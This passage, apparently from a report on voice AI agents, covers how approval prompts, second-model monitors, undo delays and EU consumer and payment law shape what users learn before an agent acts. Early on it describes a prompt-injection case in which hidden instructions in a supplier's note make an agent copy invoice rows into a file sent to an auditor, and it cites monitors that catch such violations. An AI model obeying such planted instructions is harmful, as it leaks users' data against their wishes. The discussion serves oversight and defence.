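| The exact details of the tool call | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 s |
| Those details, the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 s |
| The same facts, with a statement of the combined consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 s |

Adding the exact details cut unsafe approvals by about 12 points, but people still approved more than two in five unsafe requests, because an action's details can look harmless even when the steps that led to it do not. In one scenario, a user wants to send only summary totals to an auditor. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note make the agent copy individual invoice rows into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks to send report.csv to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name is ordinary,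 so only the earlier steps reveal the problem.

Stating the consequence seemed to reduce unsafe approvals further. After adjustment, the rate was 7.9 points lower than with the full log, but the plausible range ran from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher. Stating the consequence was no better than the log for violations that depended on several linked steps, where each group approved seven of 30.

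The consequences of an agent's run suit speech better than its logs do. An agent could say, "This file contains individual invoice rows. You asked for totals only." Saying this takes less than five seconds, while reading the underlying log aloud might take minutes.

Reading a tool call aloud word for word doesn't always tell the user what it will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, of which 31 involved approval prompts that showed a command but not its effects. For example, a request to run a file called setup.py looks routine, but the file could contain almost anything. A tool call that moves a meeting may contain only the new time, even if the calendar then notifies everyone invited. The software can announce such side effects only if it has information about them.

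### Having a second model write the summary

A second model could write the summary from the tool records, as Morae has a separate model check its results. That model might still miss the same things the agent does, particularly if both come from the same developer.

How well we can check a record of an agent's run depends on whether we have something definite to compare it with. Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that records each tool call and tracks which files the agent used to make other files. It detected 89% of 120 violations of the user's instructions. When it also blocked suspicious actions, the share of attacks that caused harm fell from 43% to 5% for one agent.

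In *AgentGUI*, Zhao, Sohn and colleagues (2026) likewise had a larger model check whether small agents had produced 15 required files from a set of patient records. After one check, completion rose from 44% to 78% for one agent and from 92% to 98% for a more capable one.

In the flight example, a second model could check that the new flight is on Friday. But the user gave no instruction about hotels, so the second model would have to recognize on its own that the room is worth mentioning. The monitors in AgentMonBench had difficulty with this kind of judgement.

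Even a good second model gives the user more to think about. *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave* (Pu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of Sidecar, an assistant that appears beside a working agent and points out decisions the agent made without asking. The 16 participants felt more involved and noticed gaps in their own instructions, but also reported more mental work. Spoken suggestions would be harder to ignore than suggestions in a panel, so the second model would need a word limit too.

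### Time to undo, and a later check on a screen

A delay before an action takes effect helps the user cancel it only if they know it is pending. If the agent holds four e-mails for ten minutes but never mentions them, the user won't know to stop them. The agent should therefore announce the action and the deadline together, for example, "I'll e-mail your four contacts at six unless you stop me."

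A delay also has to come before the action becomes irreversible. Waiting ten minutes before buying a non-refundable room could prevent the loss if the room is still available, but waiting after the purchase achieves nothing. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that permission prompts should show whether users can recover from an action. A voice agent can do this in under two seconds by saying "You can't undo this."

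Checking a screen later can reveal what the spoken message left out. Zhao and colleagues asked eight people questions about agent records, such as how the agent had spent its time. With a clearer display, they took 90 seconds per question instead of 145 and answered 93% correctly instead of 80%. But they had specific questions and guidance on where to look, while a user checking a flight change may not know there is a problem.

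People will also skip many of these checks. A user who checks one run in five and finds 39% of the hidden errors in those runs, the same rate as Dissanayake's participants, will find only about 8% of all hidden errors.

The review page should therefore begin with whatever the agent didn't say aloud. After the flight change, the moved meetings and unsent e-mails belong at the top, because the user hasn't heard about them and can still act on them. The hotel booking can go lower, since the user has already agreed to it and can't get the money back.

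## EU consumer law on channels with little time or space

An agent with a word budget has to guess which details its user would object to, but European law gives sellers less choice about what to mention. *Directive 2011/83/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2011), usually called the Consumer Rights Directive, lists what a business must tell consumers before they buy at a distance, such as online or by telephone. Article 8(4) has a shorter list for channels with "limited space or time". The notes to a 2019 amendment give the telephone, text messages and "voice operated shopping assistants" as examples of such channels.

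### The full list and the short list

The full list, in Article 6(1), had 21 points in the version that took effect in May 2022, although many apply only to certain purchases. On a limited channel, the seller must cover five of them on the channel itself. The table compares some of the main points:

| Information | Required on a limited channel? |
|---|---|
| Main characteristics of the product or service | Yes |
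| Seller's name | Yes |
| Seller's address, telephone number and e-mail address | No |
| Total price, with taxes and extra charges | Yes |
| Whether software set the price for this particular buyer | No |
| Arrangements for payment, delivery and complaints | No |
| How, when and under what conditions the buyer can withdraw | Yes, but without the standard withdrawal form |
| Who pays to return the goods | No |
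| How long the contract lasts, and how to end it if it is open-ended | Yes |

The seller can provide the rest another way, such as through a link or a freephone number, but must do so before the contract becomes binding. Afterwards, it must give the buyer a confirmation they can keep, such as an e-mail, by the time the goods arrive or before the service begins.

The directive gives sellers good reasons to comply. Buyers don't have to pay an extra charge that the seller failed to disclose. They normally have 14 days to withdraw from a contract without giving a reason, and up to 12 months more if the seller doesn't tell them about this right. In a dispute, the seller has to prove that it provided the information.

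Article 8(2) also covers orders placed electronically. Immediately before the order, the seller must state the main characteristics, the total price and the length of any commitment. The buyer must then explicitly acknowledge that ordering means paying, or the order isn't binding. Websites get this acknowledgement with a button labelled "order with obligation to pay" or something equally clear. A voice agent could instead ask, "Do you want to order it and pay ninety euros?" A stray "right", like the one Alexa detected in Portland, would not acknowledge an obligation to pay.

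### Telephone sales

Under Article 8(5), a seller that phones a consumer to sell something must say at the start who it is, on whose behalf it is calling and that the call is commercial. The rule presumably also applies when the seller's AI agent makes the call. It doesn't apply when a consumer's agent phones a hotel, because the hotel didn't make the call.

Article 8(6) lets each EU country require the seller to confirm its offer after the call, so that the consumer is bound only after signing the offer or sending written consent. The country can also require the confirmation to be in a form the consumer can keep. A "yes" on the telephone can therefore complete a purchase in some countries but not in others. Countries must report whether they use this option, and the European Commission publishes their reports.

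There is some reason to treat telephone buyers differently. In a 2019 case about pressure on consumers, an adviser to the EU's highest court argued that people choose to visit a website and can take their time there, whereas a sales call may surprise them and leaves them more passive. He also thought the information they receive by phone is of lower quality, according to the blog post *AG Campos Sánchez-Bordona's opinion on Orange Polska (C-628/17)* (2019). Written consent gives telephone buyers a chance to read the offer before they commit. But if a consumer's AI agent can send that consent by e-mail, the consumer may never see the offer.

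Financial services have had their own rules since 19 June 2026, set out in EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2022)204*. If the consumer explicitly agrees, a seller on a voice call can cover only five of 23 points before the contract:

- who it is and what its main business is
- the main characteristics of the service
- the total price
- possible taxes or costs that the consumer would pay to someone else
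- whether the consumer has a right of withdrawal, and how it works

The seller must also tell the consumer what other information is available, and send it in a lasting form immediately after the contract. If the consumer gets the required information less than a day before committing, the seller must send a reminder one to seven days after the contract that explains how to withdraw. A voice agent could send a similar reminder after other purchases, while the user can still cancel.

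### The Walbusch leaflet

The Court of Justice of the EU explained when the short list applies in *Walbusch Walter Busch* (2019). In 2014 Walbusch, a German clothing company, put a six-page advertising leaflet in newspapers and magazines. Each page measured 19 by 23.7 centimetres. Readers could order clothes with a tear-out postcard, which mentioned a right of withdrawal but not how to use it. Those details and the standard withdrawal form were on a website, under a tab labelled with the German abbreviation for general terms and conditions.

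A German association against unfair competition sued to stop the leaflet because it didn't include the form. The case reached Germany's Federal Court of Justice, which asked the EU court how to decide whether space was limited. The German court described two approaches. Under the first, only the type of medium matters, so a brochure would always need the full information and a small newspaper advertisement would not. Under the second, the seller's actual design matters, and the short list might be allowed if the full withdrawal information would take up more than, say, 10% of the advertisement.

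The EU court adopted neither. It held that national courts should take the size or length of the message as given and ask whether all the required information could objectively fit. For print, they should assume the smallest type suitable for the average person the message targets, so a leaflet for older readers might have room for less. They should disregard how the seller chose to use the space. A seller can choose a small leaflet for economic reasons, but if it fills a large one with photographs, it can't claim that it had no room.

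The same reasoning should apply to time. A seller may be able to use a short voice message, but it shouldn't be allowed to spend 30 seconds promoting a suitcase and then claim it had no time to explain the right of withdrawal. The judgment doesn't settle how the rule applies when a voice device is connected to a phone with a screen, as smart glasses usually are. A court could treat speech as the channel, or decide that the phone gave the seller plenty of space for the information.

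The court also held that, even when space is limited, the seller must give the conditions, time limit and procedure for any right of withdrawal on the channel itself, not just mention the right, because these details can affect the decision to buy. The seller can provide the withdrawal form elsewhere, and the court noted that having to supply it could be an unacceptable burden in telephone sales. Later in 2019, the EU changed Article 8(4) to explicitly exclude the form from the information required on the channel.

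In *Will the imaginary active consumers please stand up?*, Luzak (2019) criticizes the court for relying on buyers to look up the remaining information. Research suggests few people read such information, and the court didn't ask whether customers who ordered by postcard had internet access. Luzak argues that sellers could instead e-mail the form or call the buyer and explain it.

### Buying a suitcase by voice

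Suppose someone buys a suitcase through a shop's voice agent. The wording below illustrates how the agent could cover the short list and get the buyer to acknowledge the payment:

| Requirement | What the agent could say | Words |
|---|---|---|
| Main characteristics | "It's a blue cabin suitcase, fifty-five centimetres tall." | 8 |
| Seller | "The seller is Northgate Luggage." | 5 |
| Total price | "It costs ninety euros, including tax and delivery." | 8 |
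| Right of withdrawal | "You can withdraw for any reason within fourteen days of delivery by e-mailing the seller." | 15 |
| Duration | Nothing, because this is a single purchase | 0 |
| Acknowledgement | "Do you want to order it and pay ninety euros?" | 10 |

This is 46 words, which take about 18 seconds to say at 150 words a minute. Reading out all 21 points on the full list would take 84 seconds if each applied and took ten words. Even the short version covers four topics before the question, one more than Prinzo and colleagues recommend for a message to pilots. The agent could describe the suitcase and its price first, and explain the rest only if the buyer is interested.

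The right of withdrawal takes up the most time, although the buyer may care more about the suitcase's weight. The seller has to mention this right even if it thinks the buyer won't mind the omission, whereas an agent that ranks facts by its own estimates could leave it out. The short list doesn't include who pays to return the suitcase, so the message leaves that out. If the seller doesn't provide this information another way, it has to pay for the return.

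Since June 2026, the message may also need to be longer. ECC Finland's *Requirement for online stores to offer a statutory withdrawal function* says sellers must let people withdraw from a contract directly where they made it, such as on a website or in an app. Where this applies, the information about withdrawal must also say that the function exists and where to find it, according to EU Monitor's text. But the function must be legibly labelled and prominently displayed, so it is unclear how a service without a screen should provide it. A buyer can still withdraw in their own words, for instance by e-mail.

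### The hotel and the flight

The short list in Article 8(4) is less useful for the hotel night in the flight example. It would require the hotel to state its name, describe the room and give the total price. But it omits the point in the full list that requires the hotel to tell buyers they have no statutory right to withdraw from a booking for a specific date.

The directive's literal wording therefore lets the hotel provide this information another way, such as through a link. But Luzak reads the short list as also covering the absence of a right, and a court might treat "non-refundable" as one of the room's main characteristics. The newer rules for financial services remove this doubt by requiring sellers to say whether the right exists.

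The short list doesn't apply to the flight, because the directive excludes passenger transport from most of its rules. Article 8(2), on electronic orders, still applies to it. If the agent buys the flight and hotel as a package, a separate directive covers most of the sale.

The short list therefore covers only one of the nine changes in the flight plan, the hotel night, and not the cancelled seat, the meetings or the e-mails.

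### Approving the payment

Payment law adds a check on the amount and the recipient. The EU's second Payment Services Directive generally requires banks and other payment providers to verify anyone who makes a remote electronic payment. They must use at least two of three kinds of evidence: something the person knows, such as a PIN; something they have, such as a registered phone; and something they are, such as a fingerprint.

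Technical standards in Delegated Regulation 2018/389 also require the provider to make the payer aware of the amount and the payee. The authentication code must be specific to both, and it becomes invalid if either changes. If a user approves $160 for one hotel, the agent can't use that code to pay $180 or a different hotel.

It isn't clear whether speech alone can satisfy this rule. "Made aware" could include hearing the amount and the payee's name, but a related provision on security refers to information "displayed" to the payer. The payer must also prove their identity, which a spoken "yes" doesn't do. In principle, a registered device and a recognized voice could provide the two kinds of evidence without a screen. A user could also say a PIN aloud, but other people might overhear it.

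The rule has exceptions, including for some payments of up to €30 and for payees the user has marked as trusted. An agent could therefore make several small purchases without a new check each time. The rule also doesn't require anyone to tell the payer what the payment is for or whether it is refundable. If the user gives the agent the means to approve payments, the agent may receive the amount and payee without passing them on to the user.

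The EU's current payment rules still apply, but a directive and a regulation are due to replace them. The Council of the EU, which represents national governments, voted 27 to 0 on 29 October 2026 to adopt its position on the new laws, according to Berryman's *Two EU sites, two clocks* (2026).

### When the buyer has their own agent

The short list is most useful when a person talks to the seller or to the seller's own agent, because it requires the seller to state the full price and identify itself. But the directive regulates what the seller tells the buyer, not what the buyer's agent passes on. For example, a hotel could provide every required fact on its website, and the buyer's agent could read them all but tell the buyer only that it had booked a room.

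The directive doesn't specify whether telling the agent counts as telling the user. If it does, the seller has met its obligation even though the user may still know nothing about the price. Otherwise, the seller would need some way to reach the user, who may have chosen to use an agent to avoid such messages.

Some agent providers might have obligations of their own. The directive defines an online marketplace as a service that uses software to let consumers make contracts with other sellers. An agent that offers rooms from many hotels could arguably fit this definition. Its provider would then have to explain the main factors behind the ranking of offers and say whether each seller is a business. The ranking explanation could help a user understand why the agent suggested a particular hotel, but it has to be available from the page where the offers appear, and a voice service may not have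 such a page.

A company could meet all these obligations and still leave out much of what an agent's user needs to know. The lists cover the contract between buyer and seller, so they don't include side effects on other people, such as four e-mails or a change to a client's calendar. They also don't require anyone to explain that the agent assumed the user had nowhere to stay.

A seller must make the information clear and comprehensible, but usually doesn't have to check that the buyer understood it. The acknowledgement in Article 8(2) covers only the obligation to pay, so a buyer who agrees to pay €90 may still have misheard the size of the suitcase.

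The rules may soon change, because on 11 November 2026 the Commission proposed the Digital Fairness Act, together with a directive that would amend the Consumer Rights Directive. The package still needs approval from the European Parliament and the Council (EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, *The Digital Fairness Act*, 2026). The proposed act also addresses AI agents that act on people's behalf, according to Domínguez de Olazábal's *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (2026). *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) leaves open whether the act would protect consumers well enough when they use such agents.
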